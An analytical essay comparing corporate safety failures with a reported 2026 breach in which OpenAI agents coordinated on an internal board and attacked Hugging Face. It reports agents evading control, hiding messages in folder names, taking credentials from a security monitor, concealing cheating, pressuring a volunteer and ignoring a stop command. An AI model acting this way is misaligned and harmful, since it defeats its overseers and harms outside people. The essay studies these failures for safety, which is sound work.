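OpenAI invited two research organisations to study the breach: METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. The two organisations published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

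Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They had seven questions to answer, and OpenAI limited the period they could study to 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. METR could describe the terms of the inquiry, and it stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

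The investigation's terms excluded most questions about how OpenAI itself had acted. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, lists the subjects that were out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but judging how staff had responded to it was also out of scope. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not asked to confirm it.

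In late July, shortly after the breach became public, METR set out what a thorough inquiry would need, and The Decoder summarized the proposal.

| What METR thought a full inquiry would need | What the August inquiry had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main research model |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later |
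| Interviews with staff | Answers from staff, but no remit to examine OpenAI's response |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for the whole inquiry | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. Both organisations praised OpenAI for sharing so much, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. But Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Fortune asked why OpenAI had restricted it to the attack on Hugging Face when agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network.

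Whether METR's inquiry was independent depends on the definition. Unlike the factories' auditors in Gujarat, METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI computing credits for the analysis. But it needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence, and will need the cooperation of OpenAI and its rivals for future work. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

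The inquiry was therefore a partly independent check on what the agents did, but not on OpenAI's management. GM paid for Valukas's inquiry, but he could question its staff about who had known what. No comparable account exists of the discussions at OpenAI on 27 June or before the restart on 7 July.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). They warn that talk of "rogue" agents could distract investigators from managers' decisions. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

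Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, notes that employees had to decide how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when agents coordinated, and how soon to restart. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure, state attorneys general obtained commitments that left safety and security decisions like these under its nonprofit's control. The campaign argues that the nonprofit must now answer for them. OpenAI says that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board reviewed the response to the breach.

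### Similar incidents elsewhere

Before July, OpenAI and other developers already had reason to expect an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR assess their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

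The number is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests, where it picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies in the assessment shared the remaining two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's publications and only three from OpenAI's, which may just mean that Anthropic published more. METR could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much worse incidents.

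None of the agents in the 44 incidents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the records of their actions. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. OpenAI therefore already had good reason to run its monitors on the ExploitGym tests, but it failed to do so.

More cases emerged after the breach. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Google took part in METR's assessment, but the two anonymous cases cannot be traced to any company. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a badly configured test environment had let its models reach the internet during tests by outside organisations.

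OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the breach. OpenAI replied that it had considered the posts a case of misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend, similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. How OpenAI classified each incident evidently affected how urgently it acted, as it seems to have done in May.

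On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, models left instructions for themselves to hide their cheating. In others, they looked for leaked credentials or uploaded files to public websites without asking. In another, agents exchanged answers through the same internal service that they used as a message board before the breach. Fried and Sabin took the disclosures as a sign that the breach was not a one-off, and the additional incidents make OpenAI's description of it as an outlier less convincing.

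OpenAI introduced a new reporting process with these disclosures. Any employee can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially ones involving other companies, will take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, but this offers little protection if those leaders are the ones who want to keep the incident quiet. The process is voluntary and separate from state incident-reporting laws.

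The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with several companies' models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

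AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test and noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security software detected unusual data transfers.

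Once AISI staff understood the alert, they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, much faster than OpenAI had reacted in June. This is not a fair comparison of the two organisations, because OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had probably made AISI staff more watchful. Their response still shows that it was practical to stop first and investigate afterwards. AISI sells no models and has no rivals, so commercial pressure cannot explain why it kept using an outdated judgement of the risk.

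## What the cases share and where they differ

In at least five of the six failures below, someone inside the company had noticed part of the danger before anyone outside was harmed. The cases differ in how far the warning travelled and why nobody acted on it.

| Case | What insiders knew | Who could have stopped it | Pressure | Check that failed | Who exposed the fault | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
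| Ford Pinto | Engineers had seen fuel tanks rupture in crash tests | Executives who approved production, then the recall group | A 25-month schedule and limits on price and weight | The recall group judged the car by Ford's own standard | Consumer advocates, a journalist and the regulator | A recall to shield the tank |
| GM ignition switch | Engineers knew the key turned too easily, and by 2012 some knew this could disable the airbags | Three vice presidents | Cost | Committees treated stalling as an inconvenience | A police officer, university researchers and an engineer working for a victim's family | A recall, a safety vice president and 35 more investigators |
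| Boeing MCAS | A test pilot had reacted too slowly to a false activation | Programme managers and the FAA | Competition from Airbus and the cost of simulator training | Boeing's own staff did much of the FAA's checking | Boeing and investigators, after the first crash | Two sensors instead of one, and simulator training |
| GPT-4o update | Some testers thought the model seemed off | Managers who approved the launch | Growth in daily use | The user trial favoured flattery | Users, within days | Tests for sycophancy |
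| Grok update | No earlier warning is public | Unclear | Unclear | Any review of the code change missed the old instructions | Users and xAI staff, within hours | xAI removed the instructions and published the new prompt |
| Hugging Face breach | Staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet | On-call staff, who advised continuing | Unclear | Responders did not treat the alert as a reason to stop | Hugging Face | Faster alerts and a rule to pause |

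Several of the companies' checks shared a weakness with what they were checking. Ford's recall group relied on Ford's own crash standard, Boeing paid the people who certified the MAX on the FAA's behalf, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o with a user trial that measured the same approval it had trained the model to get. All the companies could also have afforded a remedy, but this similarity is less informative because a failure without an affordable remedy would not count as avoidable.

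The warnings stopped in different places, so better information sharing could have helped at GM before 2012 but would have done little for GPT-4o.

Commercial pressure is well documented at Ford, GM and Boeing, and in OpenAI's ChatGPT team. But no public evidence shows that a deadline or a rival influenced xAI's code change or the advice to continue OpenAI's hacking test in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell anything, made a similar mistake.

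### Who found the faults

Outsiders usually exposed the harm, but employees had often noticed the danger first. Ford's engineers saw fuel tanks rupture before any customer owned a Pinto, and an OpenAI team saw the agents' message board about six weeks before the break-in.

GM is the best example of outsiders understanding a fault before the company did. The Wisconsin police officer who linked the ignition switch to the airbags had no special access to GM's records. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, but according to MPR News, none of the engineers looking into the switches said they had seen it before 2014. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that it took an expert working for a victim's family to compare the old and new switches.

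These outsiders often knew less than the company, but they had a reason to keep asking questions. Hugging Face needed to protect its own servers, and the family's lawyer was trying to win a case.

Insiders sometimes expose a fault. A laboratory employee noticed the altered test cards for the Navy's steel after inspectors and auditors had missed them for decades. The table probably understates how often insiders succeed, because a fault that staff find and fix before launch rarely becomes a public case.

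### Whether the warning was in writing

Ford, GM and Boeing all had some record of the danger, as did OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. The evidence is less clear for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has described its testers' doubts without publishing their notes. For Grok, xAI has released no internal warning about the July update, though the chatbot had already failed publicly twice that year.

Written records can also leave out what people feared. According to AP, GM told its engineers not to use words such as "dangerous", "defect" or "safety" when describing problems in writing. Some employees told Valukas, who led GM's inquiry, that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want a written record. At a company like this, the lack of a written warning is poor evidence that nobody was worried.

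A written warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that neither the lawyers nor the engineers raised the ignition switch problem with top management. The people best able to demand quick answers therefore did not know about it.

### Whether anyone chose harm knowingly

None of the evidence shows that anyone at these companies wanted people to be hurt. It is harder to tell whether anyone knew of a serious danger and accepted it.

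Sources disagree about whether senior managers at Ford knowingly put profit before safety. The California Court of Appeal thought the evidence supported a finding that they had, while Lee and Ermann deny that anyone ever decided to market an unsafe car.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told staff that Valukas had found that "no employee made a tradeoff between safety and costs", according to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014). This went further than his report. According to AP, Valukas found no evidence of an "explicit" trade-off, but he described "tremendous cost pressure" and left open whether it had influenced the engineers. Documents given to Congress showed that GM had passed up a 57-cent repair to the switch in 2005. Nader, in *GM Must Pay Big for What Was Clearly an Institutional Cover-Up*, judged the delay much more harshly than Valukas did.

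Timing explains some of this disagreement. GM delayed its recall even after some staff understood the danger, and Boeing and the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. In both cases, people accepted a known danger while they worked on a remedy, probably expecting that nothing would happen in the meantime. No one is known to have done the same in the three AI failures, but no public inquiry has examined the decisions behind them.

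### Three attempts to apply past disasters to AI

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to drift towards failure as NASA did, however capable their models become. The paper compares the Challenger launch, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There, a relief valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening inside the reactor. They had become used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them.

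From these cases and earlier research, Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms, which they also see in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, means that people who want to delay a release have to prove it is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success.** Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
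- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weakening of independent oversight.** Developers define, run and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them.

The mechanisms fit some cases well. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff were used to models cheating in training and patched one trick after another, much as Thiokol's engineers had grown used to damaged O-rings. But Grok's July failure followed a single overnight change, so people had little time to get used to it. Outside oversight also couldn't have weakened much at OpenAI or xAI, because they had little of it to begin with.

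Three of the four mechanisms were present on the same Boeing aircraft. The company was under production pressure, its information was scattered, and the FAA's oversight was weak. This history does not support the contrast Barkett and colleagues draw between the historical cases, where they say the mechanisms appeared one at a time, and AI developers, who they say face all four at once.

Barkett and colleagues are more careful about what their evidence can prove. Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies. Both facts are consistent with slipping standards, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing dates to see whether policy changes followed new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate slipping standards. They have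 not yet made this comparison.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, focus on how whole organisations fail. Their title adapts Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common score for a model's performance. They argue that a high score does not make a model safe to use, and list six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risks, often because nobody sees how they combine.
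- Rewards for growth and profit outweigh safety.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins.
- Staff suppress bad news.
- Parts that each work correctly can still form a dangerous system.
- Designers leave hard decisions to operators or users, who then take the blame.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of suppressed bad news. Its risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. The right department had the warning in writing, but a written warning achieves little if managers can change the assumptions behind it.

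The last lesson applies to Boeing's reliance on pilots to correct MCAS, and may also apply to OpenAI's argument in court that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. The car's system had failed to recognise the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver.

Kroll and colleagues reject framing the subject around risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when that distracts from harm that existing systems cause in particular settings. Their approach directs attention to decisions that a company can change now, but a company that waits for a danger to become concrete may start preparing too late. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that worries about models escaping control are no longer hypothetical. Kroll and colleagues do recommend premortems, in which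 a team imagines that its project has already failed and asks why. A premortem is useful because it deals with events that have not happened, so the disagreement may be mostly about how speculative a scenario can be before it stops being useful.

An earlier report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers a simpler scheme. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) uses eleven case studies to sort past failures to follow rules and standards into three types. In this scheme, a failure is institutional if executives never committed the company to compliance, and procedural if the company's policies do not match its procedures and training. In a performance failure, an employee ignores a procedure or an automated system malfunctions.

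Under this scheme, the GPT-4o update was a procedural failure because OpenAI's policy discouraged sycophancy but its launch process did not test for it. xAI said Grok gave its "white genocide" replies in May 2025 because an employee had bypassed its code review (*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*). If that is true, the replies were a performance failure.

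The categories are less helpful for choosing a remedy. Tkeshelashvili and Saade's institutional examples include the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the blood-testing company Theranos, whose founders were convicted of fraud. Better procedures would not have stopped leaders who were deceiving people. The categories also overlap, as Tkeshelashvili and Saade acknowledge. In 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. They count this outage as a performance failure, but they also report that earlier successful updates had made the company confident in its checks, which points to a problem with how it managed risk.

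### The problem with learning from disasters

Researchers chose all these cases because they ended badly, which weakens the comparisons. Suppose that 80% of large companies have ignored an equally clear warning, usually without consequences. Then about five of any six companies would have ignored one, whether or not they had a disaster, and the table shows roughly that proportion. Nobody knows the true percentage, so the table cannot establish that ignoring warnings makes a disaster more likely.

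Companies that act on warnings are mostly missing from the record. If Ford had fitted a shield in 1970, few people would have heard of the crash tests. Kroll and colleagues point out that an accident proves a safeguard failed, but the absence of accidents does not prove it worked. In the 1980s, the Navy discovered complacency in its submarine programme and corrected it. This is a rare documented case of an organisation correcting itself in time, but nobody can tell whether it prevented a sinking.

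Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who knows how the Pinto case ended can go straight to the relevant file, but Ford's recall coordinator was handling about 100 active recall campaigns. At OpenAI, an agent's note to another agent was one of many oddities in training.

Barkett and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare, and take this as evidence that normalised deviance is a general problem. But if most organisations show these signs, the signs do little to explain why only some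 have disasters.

Despite this objection, a few clear cases can show that companies with skilled staff and a safety department can still have avoidable failures, though not how common such failures are. Evidence from before the harm also reduces the problem of hindsight. For example, GM's ignition switch fell short of the company's own specification in 2001, and a Boeing test pilot called the result of his slow response "catastrophic" six years before the first crash.

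Comparisons within a case can also help show whether a remedy would have worked earlier. GM's later cars, which had the stronger switch, were in far fewer of these crashes, which is good reason to think that fitting it sooner would have prevented some of them. The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat found that checks that depend on the company were weak in ordinary factories too, so the evidence for this problem doesn't come only from disasters.

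The cases are much weaker evidence about which companies will fail next, because successful companies also have deadlines, separate departments and employees who disagree. The cases cannot show how many disasters a particular reform would prevent.

### How AI differs from cars and aircraft

Applying these lessons to AI adds another uncertainty. Barkett and colleagues note that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault at all. But AI models can leave evidence that mechanical parts do not. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

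AI products also change much faster. Ford took 25 months to develop the Pinto, which was unusually quick for a car, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year. Each update can make earlier safety evidence outdated. A developer can withdraw a bad update quickly, but doing so does not undo a break-in that has already happened.

The biggest difference may be that an AI agent can work around a repair. Engineers who replace a faulty ignition switch or add a second safeguard to a car can usually assume that the fault will not adapt to the change, but they cannot assume this about capable agents. OpenAI says that after it rebuilt the service its agents had used as a message board, they soon created a new board by hiding messages in folder names. Axios reports that the agents later gained access to 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its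 security monitoring tool.

AI companies also have less experience to draw on. Boeing had built 737s for five decades, while Barkett and colleagues describe the leading AI developers as little more than a decade old at most. Without established safety standards, existing industry practice tends to become the standard. However, Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. That awareness may help them find dangers sooner, but it was not enough at OpenAI, which had researchers studying problems related to sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

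Kroll and colleagues think that people exaggerate how different AI is. They point out that large technology companies already keep complicated, constantly changing services running reliably. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Leaders can overrule them, but only through a deliberately difficult process that includes a written review afterwards. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for safety, but it would be harder to apply. A company can measure downtime to the minute, but it has no equally good measure of how close a model is to causing serious harm. It also loses money whenever its service fails, whereas other people may suffer most of the harm a model causes.

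## Should risk management assume that the company will err?

Past disasters are a poor guide to which company will fail next. In his 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe*, Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, argued that since nobody can make organisations reliable, society should limit how much any one of them can destroy. This remedy does not require predicting which company will fail.

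### Smaller targets

Perrow retold dozens of American disasters in his book and concluded that better organisations, executives and regulators could have prevented most of them or made them much milder. He did not expect such improvements. *Risky business*, Lewis Branscomb's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his view that "we cannot expect much from our organizations". In the last chapter, *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, Perrow blamed organisations, executives and regulators alike. As American Scientist (2008) summarises his argument, workers and managers fail to do their jobs, some executives knowingly make harmful choices, and agencies do not enforce their own rules.

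He therefore wanted to break up concentrations of dangerous materials and energy, of people living near them, and of economic power. If 1,000 tonnes of chlorine are split equally among ten depots instead of stored in one, a leak at any one depot can release at most 100 tonnes.

American Scientist objected that dispersal only moves the risk to other places, other people or a later date. The objection is partly right. If each small depot is as likely to leak as the large one, there will be ten times as many leaks, and over many years the same amount of chlorine will escape. But the worst possible leak is smaller, so Perrow's proposal makes sense where one huge accident is worse than ten small ones, for instance because the local hospital can treat 50 casualties but not 500.

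Branscomb raised a different doubt, asking in effect who would shrink the targets if executives had other priorities and governments failed to regulate. Perrow wanted a stronger government to disperse private industry, but conceded that this was politically unrealistic. One answer to Branscomb is that limiting size takes fewer good decisions than operating safely, because a company has to decide only once to build a small tank but has to run a large one properly every day. Even so, someone has to defend the limit when business is going well.

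Limiting what a single model or test can reach would be more useful than splitting an AI company into ten. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done far less damage on machines with no route to the internet, whether or not OpenAI's staff understood the alerts. Splitting a company would not necessarily help, because software is easy to copy and each of the ten new companies might train a dangerous model.

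### Good employees in careless companies

An organisation can make dangerous choices even if everyone in it means well. The forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI company that has two options. The first has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise costs nothing. The second would certainly lose the company 20% of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. If losing 20% of its market share lowers the company's value by 20%, the first option has an expected loss of 10% and the second a loss of 20%, so a company that followed only its financial interests would choose the first.

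Its employees would presumably object, but the post describes several ways in which the company could take the gamble anyway, without anyone planning it:

- People's guesses about the danger vary. If the company hires mostly those who guess low, its staff may sincerely believe that the gamble is safe.
- An employee who refuses to take part may expect the company to find a replacement who will, so refusing seems pointless unless colleagues refuse too.
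- If recognising the danger takes three facts and each is known to a different team, perhaps nobody will recognise it.

The post offers these as possibilities, not as a description of any real company. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied with guesses about which of them mattered there. Selective hiring was "very real", leogao thought, because many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. Deliberate secrecy between teams mattered less, since OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year and teams in a company growing that fast fail to talk to each other by default. People generally weren't fired for worrying about extinction, though some left because they felt sidelined. Safety research did get a large boost if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure.

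This is one person's impression, but it is more useful than the thought experiment. It suggests that a company's judgement depends heavily on who chooses to work there and what work it rewards, which are hard to correct with a new procedure. The point about firing may be out of date. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the allegation is accurate and the researchers were not punished for dissent, colleagues who cannot check this may become more cautious.

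Another reply described employees who accept a risky decision because they think a less responsible company would take over if theirs fell behind. This reasoning may be sensible at one company, but it is worrying when people at several rival companies all share it, because they cannot all work for the most responsible one.

The public also cannot count on competition to remove careless companies. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, is still a giant, as is Boeing. These two cases show that a company can remain among the largest in its industry after a major safety scandal, though they do not prove that cutting corners is profitable.

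Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) similarly objects that most published AI disaster scenarios assume fairly competent humans, so the AI has to be brilliant to defeat them. Kendiukhov thinks planners should also consider a moderately capable AI and people who make elementary mistakes, such as leaving out a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs. In one real example from the post, an alignment director at Meta connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages, and when her attempts to stop it failed, she had to run to her computer to halt it.

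A list of blunders cannot show how common they are. Companies also sometimes pay far more than 2% for safety. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The best use of the list is to find cheap remedies. At Meta, a stop command that the agent could not ignore would have been enough. One reader of the post noted that people who take incompetence seriously tend to want a pause in AI development, while those who oppose a pause tend to dismiss the concern, so hardly anyone is looking for other remedies.

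### When the safety argument is wrong

A company may also analyse a danger carefully and get the answer wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the company's argument is sound. P(X | A) is the risk the company calculated, and P(X | not A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw.

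Suppose an AI developer calculates that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is unsound, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000.

| | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in a million |
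| The argument is unsound | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| Total | | | About 11 in a million |

The risk is about eleven times what the developer calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If engineers improved the model until the calculated risk was zero, a risk of 10 in a million would remain.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Careful work on dangerous projects has gone wrong too. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because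 they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

Their main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists examined whether it could produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more of it. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. It had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the risk it calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument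 therefore doesn't prove danger, though nobody could have known this flaw was harmless before someone found it.

When a company claims that a risk is one in a million, the real risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Some people object that a mistake could equally mean that the real risk is lower than the company thinks, but Ord and colleagues accept this only for ordinary risks.

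A more serious weakness of the formula is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk were one in ten instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be about 1,000 in a million. The total would be barely above the developer's own figure if the risk were one in 100,000. The formula cannot produce a trustworthy number, but it does show where more work would help. A second team can repeat the analysis, which makes a hidden flaw less likely. The company can also add safeguards that would still work if the analysis were wrong.

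Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, when critics feared that it might create a black hole. They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, they had other reasons to think that it could not stay electrically neutral, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth without harming it. If that was wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that no such black hole could destroy the Earth quickly. Each argument was there in case the one before it failed, which is better protection than relying on a very small probability. Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the analysis, once spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, according to the legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure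 like that.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards, like the steps of an argument, can share a flaw. Suppose a developer protects a test with monitoring software, a block on internet access and a team on call, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in 1,000.

If three safeguards each fail one time in 10, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, such as a shared belief that the model is not good enough at hacking to escape, then all three will fail together from that cause 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 100. They will also fail together by coincidence 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 of the time, which is less than once in 1,000.

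| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.10% |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.07% |
| Four, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| Three, with a twentieth of failures shared | 0.59% |

A small weakness shared by all three safeguards makes the protection almost eleven times worse. Halving that shared weakness nearly halves the risk, while adding a fourth safeguard that has it too hardly helps.

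Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear weapons favoured Perrow's theory, went further, arguing that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous. He gave three reasons in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. First, the safeguards may share a weakness. For example, every additional guard is another person who might help a thief. Second, people may be less careful when they know somebody else is checking. Third, managers may use the added protection as a reason to take more risk, as drivers might go faster in a car with better brakes.

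One of Sagan's cases was a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. It was there as a back-up, watching an American radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to tell them why the radar had gone silent, just as they might have in a real attack.

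A numerical example illustrates his second reason. If a reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults, two such reviewers working independently would miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is more than the single reviewer missed. Something like this seems to have happened at GM, where an ignition switch passed through so many committees that nobody felt responsible for it.

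Sagan's argument is a good reason not to pile up similar checks, but it does not support relying on the company's first judgement. The checks need to be of different kinds, and one person must answer for each. Ord and colleagues recommend giving two teams different jobs. One team tries to assess the risk objectively while the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they repeatedly criticise each other's work. Because their jobs differ, neither team can leave its work to the other.

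### What thirty quiet releases can show

A developer's record of releasing many models without a disaster is good evidence only against a high risk per release, so it doesn't show that the developer's safeguards have worked. Suppose it has released 30 models. If each had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of having none would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a risk that high is unlikely. But the chance of having none would be 21% with a 5% risk per model, and 74% with a 1% risk.

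Statisticians commonly rule out only risks that would make the record less than 5% likely, which here means risks above about 9.5% per release. Dividing three by the number of releases gives roughly the same limit, 10%. By this shortcut, a developer would need about 3,000 quiet releases to show that the risk was below one in 1,000.

The 10% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and a developer may have other good evidence that it is very low. But we can't tell from the record alone whether a developer is safe or has been running a 5% risk with each release. The calculation also assumes that all the releases were equally dangerous. If models are becoming more capable, 30 releases without incident are even weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

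Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a risk estimate also predicts minor accidents, people can check whether those happen as often as predicted. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, for example, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. That single exercise would have shown anyone who expected this once in 1,000 runs that their estimate was far too low.

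### What distrust costs

Even if we assume that the company will err, outsiders may not judge better. A developer's staff have trained the model, run the tests and seen the failures, so they know far more about it than an inspector who visits for a week. The FAA had this in mind when it let Boeing's employees do much of its certification work.

But a developer that knows its product well can still misjudge its dangers. OpenAI's responders had the main facts in June 2026 but advised continuing the test. An outside body can use the developer's knowledge without accepting its verdict, by requiring evidence for each claim or by fixing in advance which events must stop a test. Outside bodies also make mistakes, as the FAA did when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Risk management therefore has to assume that regulators will err too, which is a reason to prefer safeguards that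 need nobody's judgement at the critical moment, such as a test machine with no internet connection.

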